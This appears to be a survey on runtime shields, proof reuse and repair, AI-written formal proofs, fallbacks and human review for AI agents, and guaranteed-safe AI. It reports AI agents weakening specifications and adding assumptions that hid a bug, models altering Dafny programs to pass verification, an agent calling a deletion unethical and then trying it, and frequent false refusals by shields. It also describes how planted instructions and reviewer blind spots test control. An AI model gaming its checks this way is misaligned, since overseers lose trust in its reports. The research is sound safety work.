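In the safety game, the agent automatically wins if the environment does something the model rules out. The shield therefore doesn't have to guard against events the model treats as impossible, but it guarantees nothing if one occurs. Suppose someone fits a stronger pump to the water tank, and 3 litres can now flow in each second. The shield still lets the agent open the valve at 93 litres, and three seconds later the level may have reached 102.

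A shield can tolerate some errors in its model. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) proved that a shield against all accidents needs to know only which outcomes are possible, not how likely they are. The model must include every outcome that does occur. It may also include outcomes that never occur, though the shield may then block harmless actions.

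Carr and colleagues also deal with environments that the agent can't fully observe. Their shield keeps a list of every state consistent with the observations so far, and allows an action only if it is safe from all of them. If the tank's gauge may be wrong by 1 litre and earlier readings don't narrow this down, a reading of 93 could mean 94, so the shield doesn't let the agent open the valve. In their experiments, agents could learn to imitate the shield if the researchers switched it off gradually. That may be useful when accidents do little harm, but the safety proof no longer applies once the shield is off.

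Engineers can also check the model during the run. Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer's ModelPlex, first published in 2014, turns a verified model into a formula that a monitor checks against successive measurements. For the tank, the formula would limit the rise in level to 2 litres per second. With the stronger pump, the level could go from 93 to 96 litres in the first second, and the monitor would raise an alarm. A fallback could then close the valve immediately. This breaks the three-second rule and may wear the valve, but a flood would be worse. The monitor can't prevent a disaster that is itself the first departure from the model, such as a burst tank.

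Nathan Fulton and Platzer applied these monitors to reinforcement learning in 2018. Their agent may choose only actions proved safe while the measurements fit the model. When they don't fit, it may try other actions, because the proof no longer shows which ones are safe. Another approach is to correct the model. In *Automata Learning meets Shielding*, Tappler et al. (2022) learn it from observed behaviour and compute shields from the result. A learned model may omit a rare danger that nobody has observed.

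Software now automates much of the calculation but not the modelling. The tool in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still requires the user to describe the environment in a formal language. It can replace probabilities with worst-case choices, which protects against wrong probabilities in the model but not against outcomes the model leaves out.

### Language-model agents

A language model that uses software tools can also have a shield if engineers can predict what each tool call will do. Power grids suit this approach because engineers can simulate a switching decision before anyone carries it out. *SiLR* (2026), on language-model agents for grid control, assumes that an attacker may already control the model, so it checks each action after the model proposes it.

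*Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) describes a way to build a shield that doesn't refuse every action. The method begins with all actions allowed and forbids them one at a time, starting with the action whose removal gains the most safety for the least loss of freedom. It stops once the calculated risk is within the limit. The method always finds a safe shield, though not necessarily the least restrictive one.

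False refusals can be common. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) reports a small test in which a shield checked the tool calls of a 3-billion-parameter language model. No run reached a prohibited state, even when attackers had planted instructions for the model. But the shield refused an average of 4.6 calls per ordinary run and 2.4 per run under attack.

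### Which changes leave the proof intact

The learner may change without limit, but only in ways that the shield's calculation ignores. For the water tank, this gives:

| Change | Does the proof still hold? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| New weights or a new learning algorithm | Yes | The calculation covers every policy |
| New rewards | Yes | The calculation doesn't use rewards |
| New odds for the same outcomes | Yes, unless the shield allows some risk | Only risk limits depend on the odds |
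| A new action, such as opening a second inlet | No | The model doesn't include its effects |
| A new gauge for the shield | Only if its errors fit the model | The shield may mistake the water level |
| A stronger pump | No | The level can rise faster than the model allows |

An extra sensor that only the agent uses is harmless, because the shield doesn't rely on it.

Even new weights and rewards can make an accident more likely, because they can take the agent into situations where the model is wrong. Suppose the model leaves out the fact that the valve sticks if it stays open for more than a minute. An agent that switches the valve every few seconds never encounters this. If its designers then reward it for switching less often, it may leave the valve open long enough to stick and flood the room, even though the proof is as valid for the new policy as for the old one.

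New actions matter most for language-model agents, because these agents can write their own tools. *SiLR* points out that earlier shields assume a fixed set of actions. A shield can keep its guarantee by refusing every action outside its model, as long as the agent can't reach a new tool through an old one. If the shield's model includes a general command such as "run this program", the agent can add new actions without the shield receiving an unfamiliar request.

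## Proving a system safe again after a component changes

A shield's proof covers every policy the learner might adopt, so retraining can't invalidate it. Other guarantees depend on the component that changes. One version of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones, uses neural networks to advise when to turn. Engineers want a proof that if another aircraft is straight ahead and closing in, the network never outputs "clear of conflict". Such a proof applies to only one set of weights, so they need a new proof each time they retrain the network.

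### Splitting a network into cases

Most units in such a network compute ReLU(z), which is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose a tiny network has one input, x, between −1 and 1, and adds the outputs of two units, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x). Engineers want to prove that the sum is never more than 1.

A simple analyser that tracks only the range of each number finds that each unit outputs between 0 and 1, so it can show only that the sum is at most 2. The verifier therefore splits the problem into two cases. If x is zero or more, the second unit outputs 0 and the first outputs x, so the sum is at most 1. If x is negative, the first unit outputs 0 and the second outputs at most 1. The property holds in both cases, so it holds for every input.

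In this method, called *branch and bound*, the verifier keeps splitting any case the analyser can't settle, one unit at a time, until every case passes or it finds an input that breaks the property. With 50 units there could be 2⁵⁰ cases, or about a quadrillion, so choosing the splits well matters a great deal.

The splits form a tree, and *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) presents a way to reuse that tree when the weights change. Its example is a network with four ReLU units whose output must never fall below −14. At first the analyser can show only that the output is at least −21. The verifier splits four times to reach five cases that pass, which takes nine runs of the analyser, including four that fail.

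Now someone changes the weights slightly. Starting again would take another nine runs. With the old tree, the verifier can go straight to the five final cases, and all of them pass. If it also removes the first split, which had barely helped, only three final cases remain, so three runs are enough.

The shortcut is sound because the verifier reuses only the old proof's division into cases. The cases still cover every input, and the analyser checks each one with the new weights. If a case fails, the verifier splits it further.

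Ugare and colleagues tested this on networks with 300 to 9,508 neurons, after rounding the weights to 16 or 8 bits to make the networks run more efficiently. Verification was 2.4 times faster on average for image classifiers and 3.8 times for the ACAS Xu networks. In the best case, verification time fell from 75.5 seconds to 1.7, a factor of 43. Larger changes to the weights reduced the speed-up. For one handwritten-digit classifier, it was 4.4 times with 16-bit rounding but only 2.0 times with 8-bit rounding.

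They also calculated how much the last layer can change before the old cases might fail. Let m be the smallest margin by which any case passed, and η the greatest possible length of the vector entering the last layer. For a limit on a single output, the old cases are certain to pass if the change in the weights (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) is at most m/η. If m is 2 and η is 40, the weights can change by up to 0.05.

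### Checking one layer at a time

*Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks* (Cheng and Yan, 2020) reuses the range that the old proof calculated for each layer's output. Suppose a network has three layers with one unit each. The first layer outputs a value between 0 and 4, and each of the other two multiplies its input by 1.5. The old proof therefore has ranges of 0–4, 0–6 and 0–9. The safe limit is 10.

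Engineers then fine-tune the network, which means training it a little more. The old proof carries over if three conditions hold:

- The new first layer keeps every permitted input within 0–4.
- The new second layer takes everything in 0–4 to somewhere in 0–6.
- The new third layer takes everything in 0–6 to at most 10.

Each condition concerns a single layer, so computers can check them all at the same time. If the second layer now multiplies by 1.45, it still meets the second condition. If it multiplies by 1.6, its output can reach 6.4 and the condition fails. Engineers can then check the wider range against the third layer, which turns 6.4 into 9.6, still below the limit. In the worst case, they can't reuse any of the old proof and have to verify the whole network again.

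The old proof may have been about a simpler network whose possible outputs include all those of the real one. In that case, the proof also holds for the new version if the simpler network's possible outputs include all of the new version's.

Cheng and Yan tried layer-by-layer checking on a one-tenth-scale car that follows a track by camera. For four fine-tuned networks, the new proof took 38, 4, 5 and 9 per cent of the original time, with its parts running in parallel. But the verification tools of the time couldn't handle the whole network, so they left the image-processing layers unchanged and verified only the layers after them. The proof therefore doesn't show that the network recognises the track.

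Verifiers can now handle much larger networks, but mostly for narrow properties. The benchmarks of VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition, have included an image classifier with about 138 million weights, but the property to prove is only that small changes to one picture don't change the answer. Proofs about wide ranges of inputs, like the one about an approaching aircraft, are mostly for networks with hundreds or thousands of neurons. Newer methods also reuse work from earlier proofs. The one in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) records combinations of cases it has ruled out so that later searches can skip them. Language models have billions of weights, and nobody has formally defined a good answer to check them against.

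### Repairing a proof about code

Even a trivial change to ordinary code can break a proof about it. For example, the proof that joining two lists adds their lengths has one case for the empty list and one for a list with an item added at the front. If a programmer swaps the order of these two cases in the definition of a list, lists behave exactly as before. But the proof still handles the cases in the old order, so the proof assistant may reject it and many other proofs about lists.

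*Proof Repair across Type Equivalences* (Ringer, Porter and colleagues, 2020) presents Pumpkin Pi, a tool that repairs proofs after a data type changes. It uses two conversions between the old type and the new, each of which undoes the other, to turn old functions and proofs into ones about the new type. The proof assistant then checks the result. *Proof Repair across Quotient Type Equivalences* (Viola, Fan and Ringer, 2023) extends the method to types in which different stored values count as equal, as 1/2 and 2/4 do.

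The old and new types must hold the same information. Adding the "available" field to the bank's type meets this condition because the field always equals the balance minus the pending payments. Allowing overdrafts doesn't, because a balance of −$20 has no counterpart in the old type. Engineers would have to write new proofs about overdrawn accounts.

### What changes to seL4 cost

The seL4 operating-system kernel shows how much work proofs about real software used to take. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), the kernel has 8,700 lines of C, and its proof took 200,000 lines and 20 person-years. About nine of those person-years went into reusable methods and tools.

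In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues, who verified the seL4 kernel, described how much work it took to verify later changes. The proof was easy to update after small local optimisations. A new system call that combined several existing ones took a day to design and build, and less than a week to verify. But a new kind of permission for replying to messages, which changed less than 5 per cent of the code, took about a person-year to verify. It broke invariants that much of the rest of the kernel relied on, so the team had to revise proofs about code that hadn't changed.

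### Assume-guarantee contracts

Engineers can limit how far a change spreads by giving each component a *contract*, which states what the component assumes about its surroundings and what it guarantees in return. A braking system might have three:

| Component | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Distance sensor | Visibility of at least 100 metres | Readings within 1 metre of the true distance |
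| Brakes | A dry road | Deceleration of at least 5 m/s² |
| Decision module | Readings within 1 metre, deceleration of at least 5 m/s² | The car stops before the obstacle |

Engineers prove that each component meets its contract, and that the sensor and brakes guarantee what the decision module assumes. If they replace the sensor's software, they have to prove only that the new software meets the sensor's contract. A sensor accurate to 0.5 metres still meets the contract, because it guarantees more than before. If the sensor is accurate only to 2 metres, it breaks the contract, and they must also prove the decision module again with the larger error. The proof about the brakes remains valid in either case.

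Contracts that depend on each other need more care. Suppose two programs must each output 0 as long as the other does. If both output 1 from the start, neither has broken its contract, because the other didn't output 0. The remedy is to require both to start at 0, and to require each to output 0 next if the other has output only 0 so far. Then neither can be the first to output 1. This argument works for safety properties, where every violation has a first moment, but not for liveness properties. If two programs must each reply eventually provided the other does, both can wait forever without breaking their contracts.

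The ranges that Cheng and Yan save for each layer are also contracts. Contracts also explain how much proof work each change to seL4 required. The combined system call left existing invariants unchanged, while the new permission changed what many other functions could assume. The number of changed lines is therefore a poor guide to how much work a new proof will take.

### Proofs written by AI

AI has made these proofs much faster to produce. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used AI agents to verify xv6, a small teaching kernel with 6,657 lines of code. This took 102 days, including developing a new proof framework. The proof has about 1.6 million lines, or 240 for each line of the kernel, compared with 23 for seL4. The seL4 proof took 20 person-years, but the theorems are different, so the comparison is only rough.

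The proof is about xv6's compiled instructions, and any edit to xv6 can move instructions throughout the program. An agent repaired all the proofs within several hours of each change. Kaashoek and Zeldovich also had agents write tools to make later repairs easier, such as scripts that update addresses throughout the proofs. Each function has its own specification and proof, and a file that links it to proofs about the functions it calls, so agents can work on many functions at once. Changing the specifications took much longer because it affected many files.

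Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a larger project with Theorem, a formal-methods company. Anthropic's model Claude wrote proofs about 123 open-source libraries that Google already tests by *fuzzing*, running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to look for crashes. The proofs total 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the work took a few weeks and that Claude patched some bugs along the way.

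The proofs cover 239 of the small programs that Google uses for these tests. Each proof shows that for any input under 64 megabytes, the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. It applies to a single-threaded program on a model of a RISC-V processor and Linux, with a fixed amount of memory. The proofs don't show that the libraries give correct answers, so an image decoder that turned every file into a black square could satisfy the same property.

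Google DeepMind has proved more specific properties of the messaging app Signal. Its agents verified Signal's core cryptographic protections down to machine instructions, according to *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026). The proof covers a program for one-to-one messaging, not the whole Signal library (EconoTimes, *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness*, 2026).

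Many broken proofs need only a small repair. In *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?* (2026), researchers rewrote programs without changing their behaviour, for example by moving code into a helper function. Changing a single name in the proof fixed 109 of the 139 failures where they tried it. Among proofs of 10 to 30 lines, AI-written proofs still worked after 43 per cent of the rewrites, compared with 11 per cent for the reference proofs.

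It's less clear how much an old proof helps an AI write a new one. *VeriPy Source-Preserving Verification and Compatibility Checking for Python Components* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-6 Astra tried to prove twelve updates, twice each with the old proofs and twice without. Its first response was a valid proof in 12 of the 24 trials with the old proofs and 5 of the 24 without them. But the old proofs also contained facts about a text-matching library. In a later test on the relevant component, the gap closed when the model was given those facts both with and without the old proof. Khrulev (2026) found in *BlueprintRepair* that rewriting a whole file of Lean proofs cost about twice as much per solved problem as making restricted edits.

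An AI may also change the theorem to make it easier to prove. Early in the xv6 project, agents sometimes weakened a function's specification, and one added an unproved assumption that hid a bug. At one point, the crash-recovery theorem assumed that every reboot restored the disk's original contents, so it proved nothing about recovery. The agents had recorded this in a long design document, but the researchers noticed it only when they asked whether the project was finished. *CAPRI* (2026) proposes a separate checker that rejects any repair that alters protected text, such as the theorem. That checker and the proof assistant would both belong to the trusted core.

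### What cheap proof leaves for runtime checks

If engineers can prove every new version safe overnight, they may not need a runtime check. A proof causes no false alarms and requires no fallback while the program runs. It can also establish properties that no monitor can enforce, such as always finishing or never leaking a key, although the xv6 proof doesn't yet cover either kind of property. If the proof of a new version fails, the old version stays in use.

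Re-proving a system overnight is too slow when a component changes every minute, such as the controller of a robot that learns as it moves. Proofs also depend on assumptions about everything outside them. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the programmer kirancodes fuzzed a verified compression program and found a memory error in the Lean runtime, the supporting code on which the program ran. A sandbox around the program could have limited the damage. If a proof about a car's brakes assumes a dry road, a runtime monitor might detect that the road is wet.

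Above all, someone has to state the safety property to be proved. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) argues that as proofs get easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to writing specifications and choosing models. Runtime assurance also requires a specification, but it can sometimes be much simpler. To prove that a neural network drives safely, engineers would need to describe what its camera might see and how it should respond, whereas for a decision module they would need only the car's speed, its distance from obstacles and a model of its brakes.

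Engineers can choose between the two methods for each component, because a runtime check can also enforce a contract. The rest of a program can rely on Sha's wrapper to return the right items in order, whether or not anyone has proved the fast sort inside it correct. If someone later proves that the sort meets the same contract as the wrapper, engineers can remove the wrapper without changing any other proof.

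## What an AI agent can fall back to

Sha's wrapper works because bubble sort can sort any list that ComplexFastSort leaves behind. Simplex likewise needs a fallback that is safe from every state the decision module permits. For a car, the fallback can be hard braking. An AI agent that writes code, sends messages and spends money has no obvious equivalent. The core could stop the agent, refuse a single action, undo earlier actions, or hand the task to a person or a simpler program, but each of these is safe in some states and harmful in others.

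### Stopping halfway

Suppose an online shop stores its prices in dollars and wants to store them in cents. An agent closes the shop for ten minutes to multiply a million prices by 100. It will then reopen the shop with new code that reads cents. After converting 400,000 prices, the agent reaches its spending limit and the core stops it.

For a $19.99 product, the database now holds 1,999 if the agent has converted the price and 19.99 if it hasn't. If the shop reopens with the old code, it will charge $1,999 for a converted product, and with the new code it will charge 20 cents for an unconverted one. The shop therefore has to stay closed, and loses sales every minute. Running the conversion again from the beginning would make things worse, because it would convert the first 400,000 prices twice.

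Letting the agent finish would do less harm in this case, but a core that never interrupted unfinished work would be useless against a faulty agent. It is better to prepare the fallback before the first change. If the agent writes the new prices in a separate column and leaves the old ones unchanged, the old code can reopen the shop at any moment. This applies the idea of the recoverable set to data, because the core allows the first step only if it has a fallback from every state the migration passes through.

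Refusing a single action can do the same damage, so refusal is a good fallback only when doing nothing is harmless. For example, if the core refuses only the last step, which is to reopen the shop, the shop stays closed.

The core also has to refuse harmful actions itself. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents*, ran a small test on older models such as GPT-4o. One agent, told to delete a patient's record "just for fun", replied that this was unethical and illegal, but then read the database and tried to run code to remove the record. Another agent calculated an average correctly, then repeated the calculation until it ran out of turns. Stopping that agent would have been harmless, because it had only read a file.

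### Undoing and compensating

Databases can undo changes with a transaction, a group of changes that either all take effect or all disappear. If the agent had converted every price in one transaction, stopping the agent partway would have restored the old prices. But a long transaction locks parts of the database, and shorter ones that need those parts have to wait.

*SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposes splitting a long transaction into a sequence of shorter ones, called a saga. Other transactions can run between the steps. The database guarantees that either all the steps finish or *compensating transactions* amend the steps that finished.

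Suppose an agent books a $400 flight and a $300 hotel room, then finds that the conference is full. Compensating transactions cancel the hotel and then the flight, but the airline keeps a $50 fee. The customer ends up in an acceptable position, though not the original one. Cancelling also doesn't help another traveller who may have found the plane full in the meantime and paid more elsewhere.

The compensating steps belong to the trusted core, because they run when the agent has failed. The core has to record which steps have finished, and keep trying if the hotel's website is down. It may also have a deadline. If free cancellation ends at 6 p.m., the core has to start cancelling before then.

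An agent cannot undo a sent message, because it would have to restore everything the message changed, including what the recipient knows. A second email can correct a wrong price, but by then the recipient may have placed an order or forwarded the first email. The core can hold each message for ten minutes, during which cancelling it has no side effects, or it can send messages only after every other step has succeeded. Holding messages also delays urgent ones, and it helps only if someone notices the mistake before the message goes out.

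### A contract around every model call

Handing over to a simpler program works best when the core can check an output before anyone acts on it. Banerjee, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SEVerA*, use this approach for agents that a language model writes and then improves. They put a wrapper around each call to a model, with a contract that the output must satisfy:

1. Ask the model for an output.
2. Return the output if it satisfies the contract.
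3. Otherwise, tell the model which conditions failed and ask again, up to five attempts in all.
4. If every attempt fails, return the output of a fallback program that a verifier has proved to satisfy the contract.

In one test, the model annotates programs written in the Dafny language to help its built-in verifier prove them correct. Models sometimes cheat by changing the program into one that is easier to prove, so the contract requires valid Dafny code that differs from the original only in its annotations. The fallback returns the original program unchanged, which always satisfies the contract.

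SEVerA builds an agent in four stages. In *ideation*, a planning model proposes wrapped calls, each with its own contract and fallback. In *search*, it writes a program that uses these calls. In *verification*, Dafny's verifier checks the fallbacks and proves that the program meets the user's specification. In *learning*, SEVerA trains the models inside the wrappers to do the task better.

Let θ stand for a model's parameters and f_θ(x) for the output of the wrapped call on input x. Φ(x) means that the input is valid, and Ψ(x, y) that output y satisfies the contract. The theorem is that

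for every θ and every x, Φ(x) ⇒ Ψ(x, f_θ(x)).

As in Sha's sort, the output either passed the check or came from the fallback. The guarantee holds in both cases whatever the value of θ, so it still holds after any retraining. The proof that the whole program meets its specification also still holds, because it uses only the contracts. Both results assume that the checking functions and the facts stated about them are correct.

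Banerjee and colleagues tested SEVerA on Dafny programs, on customer-service requests from a benchmark called τ²-bench, and on maths problems from GSM-Symbolic. None of its outputs broke a constraint. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, and how often the fallback supplied the final output:

| Test | Best earlier method | SEVerA | Fallback alone | Fallback used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEvalDafny | 86.9 | 97.0 | 5.1 | 5.1 |
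| DafnyBench | 81.6 | 89.1 | 29.3 | 7.9 |
| τ²-bench, retail | 42.2 | 53.6 | 5.2 | 15.6 |
| τ²-bench, airline | 39.4 | 52.6 | 5.4 | 21.6 |
| GSM-Symbolic | 44.7 | 66.0 | 0.0 | 2.1 |

Without checks, the small model that SEVerA used broke the airline's policies 68.4 per cent of the time. The airline test had only 38 tasks, and SEVerA led by five. The Dafny and customer-service tests involved no retraining. On GSM-Symbolic, retraining raised the score from 53.2 to 66.0 per cent, still with no violations.

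The "fallback alone" column shows that a safe default can be useless. An unchanged program satisfies the contract but usually leaves the task undone. A car's fallback is only temporary, but in SEVerA the fallback's output is sometimes the final answer, which happened about a fifth of the time on the airline tasks.

### Sorting tools by what the system can undo

SEVerA's fallback replaces an output before it has any effect. Eisenach, George and colleagues (2026), in *L3M*, describe an Amazon system for running agents that also deals with effects that have already happened. It puts each kind of effect that a tool can have into one of four classes:

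- *Read-only* effects change nothing.
- *Reversible* effects are ones the system can fully restore.
- *Agent-reversible* effects are ones where the system can restore the agent's own state, but the outside world may already have seen the change.
- *Irreversible* effects are all the rest.

A tool is classed by its least reversible effect, so a tool that edits a file and then fetches a web page is irreversible. But if the agent's permissions limit the reach of every effect in advance, for example to a list of named websites, the tool counts as "tame" even if nobody can undo them. Agents use tame tools without asking. By default, a tool whose effects the system can neither undo nor limit in advance, such as a general command line (a shell), goes to review every time. L3M works out each tool's class from its effects, and won't start if a tool is declared more reversible than those effects allow.

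Before a tool changes a file, L3M saves the old contents in the version-control system Git. Returning the agent to an earlier turn restores every file it has changed since. Eisenach and colleagues proved that the restored contents match the originals if Git returns what it stored. The saved copies last only until Git's routine clean-up deletes them, and L3M can't take back anything that has left the machine.

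Crashes are another difficulty. If a machine fails after an agent makes a payment but before L3M records the result, the log doesn't show whether the payment went through, so retrying could pay twice. The payment service has to either report whether it went through or treat a repeated request as the same payment.

Limiting an action's reach in advance is not a fallback. An agent allowed to publish files to one approved site can still publish a password there without review. Eisenach and colleagues acknowledge that L3M can no longer control the password after that.

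When a call needs review, a second model reads it along with the agent's reason and judges whether the call is safe. This reviewer may also suggest a safer alternative. For example, if the agent wants to search files with a shell command, the reviewer can suggest a search tool that needs no review. The agent then keeps the call, replaces it or withdraws it. If it keeps a call that the reviewer considers unsafe, it sends a defence and the reviewer decides again. A person sees the call only if the two models still disagree. If nobody is available, a setting chosen in advance rejects or approves the call.

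Eisenach and colleagues tested an agent on 37 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench, with three attempts at each. The agent solved 41.7 per cent of the tasks at least once with an unreviewed shell, and 27.0 per cent with tame tools alone. With review on, about 90 per cent of shell calls were eventually judged safe, and about 6 per cent were replaced by tame tools. Review added roughly 85 per cent more model calls but made no clear difference to the success rate. The test did not measure whether review catches harmful calls.

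### Handing over to a person

In that test, a quarter of all tool calls were shell calls, and 2.4 per cent of the reviewed ones led to a disagreement that a person had to settle. Suppose a company runs 100 agents that each make 1,000 tool calls a day, at the same rates. If people spent two minutes reviewing every shell call, the work would take about 840 hours a day. With the reviewer model, they would settle only about 600 disagreements a day, which would take 20 hours.

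That is a large saving, but 600 requests a day is still a lot, and people who see many similar requests tend to start approving them without reading them. People also see only the calls on which the two models disagree, so if both models miss the same danger, nobody reviews the call. Separately written programs often share mistakes in this way.

A person also takes time to respond. If the core stops the price conversion at 3 a.m. and nobody answers until 8, the shop stays closed for five hours. So before handing over to a person, the system needs another fallback that keeps everything safe while it waits. Auto GCAS can't hand over to a pilot who has passed out.

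### The cost of refusing when in doubt

A system *fails closed* if it refuses whatever it can't confirm is safe. Even rare refusals of safe steps can stop an agent from finishing long tasks. If the core wrongly refuses 1 per cent of steps and each refusal ends the task, an agent finishes a 100-step task only 37 per cent of the time.

Refusing the step and letting the agent try something else is less disruptive. In the L3M test, the agent solved 43.2 per cent of tasks when the system rejected every disputed call and 40.5 per cent when it approved them. With only 37 tasks, that difference is too small to be meaningful. Retrying adds no risk when the check is exact, as in SEVerA, but it does when the reviewer can make mistakes, as in L3M.

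As with Auto GCAS, frequent refusals also tempt people to switch the checks off.

### Stopping as company policy

In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own AI models, which THE Journal described in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). Under the draft, a model must accept being shut down and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft was not yet using the draft in training.

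In October Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued that businesses should treat AI models as insider risks. *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he set out seven rules, one of which requires an emergency brake so that an authorised person can always stop a model in the middle of a task. Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft CEO Nadella Calls for 'Emergency Brake' on Advanced AI* (2026) adds that companies should not simply rely on model makers' assurances.

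The two policies put the safeguard in different places. A model trained to accept shutdown is still an untrusted component, and nobody has proved that it will behave as trained. A brake outside the model can belong to the trusted core and work whatever the model does, but it doesn't repair a half-converted price list. Free Press Journal's *'Assume AI Models Are Compromised'* lists tamper-proof activity logs among Nadella's other measures. These would help with the repair by showing whoever takes over which prices the agent had already changed.

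### Where a real fallback exists

How good a fallback an agent can have depends on the task:

| Task | Fallback | When it stops working |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting, or other work with a complete specification | A slower verified program | Never, if there is time to run it |
| Writing code that nobody uses yet | Keep the old version | When the new version goes into use |
| Editing local files | Restore saved copies | When the copies expire or another program acts on the edit |
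| Changing a live database | Keep the old data beside the new | When customers start adding data that the old form can't hold |
| Booking and buying | Cancel | At the cancellation deadline, and fees may remain |
| Sending messages | Hold, then cancel | When the message leaves |
| Running a power grid | A simpler controller | When conditions exceed what it can handle |

Programming is the common use of AI agents best suited to fallbacks, because developers already keep old versions and test new ones before release. Power grids need a working fallback more than most systems, because customers lose power if the controller stops.

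Many agents take several kinds of action in one task, and some of these can't be undone. If an agent changes a shop's code and emails the shop's customers about the change, the core can restore the code but not recall the emails. For actions like the email, the core has to detect harm before the action happens, which requires a rule that defines harm.

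## Writing safety invariants for open-ended consequences

Engineers can write an aircraft's invariant in terms of a few quantities that its sensors measure, such as height, speed and distance from the terrain. "Cause no serious harm" is much harder to express in measurable terms. Suppose a clinic has an AI agent that fills cancelled appointments and can read the calendar, move patients to other times and text them. Moving an appointment badly could hurt someone, so the core needs a rule for blocking such changes.

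The designers have to specify what counts as harm. A week's delay hardly matters for a routine check-up but could be serious for a patient with a suspicious mole. Delaying one patient may also let another be seen sooner.

The core has to observe the relevant facts. Even if everyone agrees that urgent patients shouldn't wait, a patient's urgency may appear only in a scanned letter that nobody has entered in the database.

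The core also has to predict what the move will lead to. An aircraft's path over the next few seconds follows from physics, but whether a delay harms a patient depends on how a disease develops over weeks and on what the patient and several doctors do in the meantime.

Some tasks pose only some of these difficulties. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) tests AI advice in industrial plants, where engineers can name the main harms and often have simulators to predict them. Observation can still go wrong, as when an AI correctly works out that a chemical reactor is losing its cooling but recommends an action that relies on a suspect flow reading. For each proposed action, ADMITBench checks the evidence, the plant's procedures and the simulated consequences. The AI can't shorten the simulated period to hide delayed damage.

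### A world model, a specification and a verifier

In 2024 David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and other researchers proposed an approach called *guaranteed safe AI*, which has three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world. A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. Assuming the world model is right, a *verifier* proves either that the AI meets the specification or that the probability of it failing to do so is below some bound. Simplex has the same components on a small scale, in its equation for the plant, its limits on the plant's state and its proof about the ellipsoid.

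Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component, so a project can start low and improve:

- World models range from none, through neural networks that nobody can interpret and causal models that experts have checked, to models with a proof that they agree with the laws of physics.
- Specifications range from none, through examples of behaviour that people approve of, to a complete formal account of what people want.
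- Verifiers range from no guarantee, through tests on sample cases, to a full proof.

A modest version for the clinic might use past records to estimate the chance that a delay puts a patient in hospital, and require that chance to stay below 1 in 10,000 for each move.

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) argues that only proof can guarantee control of AI more capable than people. No AI can prove a false theorem, and a 300-line program can check a proof regardless of who wrote it. The paper proposes using secure hardware to enforce the rules, so that a drone or DNA synthesiser would act only after a built-in checker confirmed that the action was allowed.

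The argument starts from Gödel's completeness theorem, which implies that a statement true in every possible case has a proof. A computer has a finite number of states. If there is no proof that it is safe, some sequence of events must make it unsafe, and a capable enough adversary may find that sequence. This argument is convincing only for a computer that engineers have described completely.

Tegmark and Omohundro divide the work into four steps: discover an algorithm, specify what the code must do, write the code, and prove that it meets the specification. In 2023 they considered the last two the hard ones and expected AI to make them much easier, as it has. Tegmark (2025) reported in *Provably Safe AI* that AI successfully wrote verified code 82 per cent of the time in Dafny and 27 per cent in Lean, and a year later AI agents had verified the whole xv6 kernel. Tegmark and Omohundro wanted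 people to remain in charge of the specification, with help from AI, and specification is now the hard step for open-ended harms.

One proposal is to start with requirements that are easy to state, such as that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials, and to leave requirements like "don't drive humanity extinct" for later.

### The Safeguarded AI programme

Dalrymple tried to put these ideas into practice at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) through the *Safeguarded AI* programme, which has £59 million in funding according to ARIA's page on it. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that AI could do useful work under mathematical guarantees in areas where mistakes are dangerous. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only behind a verified "gatekeeper".

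ARIA has since cancelled a planned phase of the programme's machine-learning research because ordinary frontier models were improving so fast that Dalrymple expected them to gain many of the necessary skills anyway (*AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, 2025). Ammann has replaced Dalrymple as director. According to Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's thesis of May 2026, the £18 million set aside for that research went to tools for modelling and verification instead. Ammann also writes that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely.

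ARIA also dropped a planned round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. It is spending £22 million on eight projects, which range from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices. The programme ends in late 2027. Dalrymple, now a technical adviser to the programme, has moved away from formal verification in his own thinking about alignment, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*.

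### Objections to guaranteed safety

Andrew Dickson made a detailed case against this approach in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). Dickson argues that proofs are about symbols, so a proof about the physical world is about a model of it, and such models are usually rough. To prove that a new DNA sequence can't harm anyone, engineers would need a precise model of the human body, along with measurements that nobody has. More capable AI wouldn't remove the need for those measurements. Checking a proof about a machine also requires repeated inspections to confirm that the machine still matches its design.

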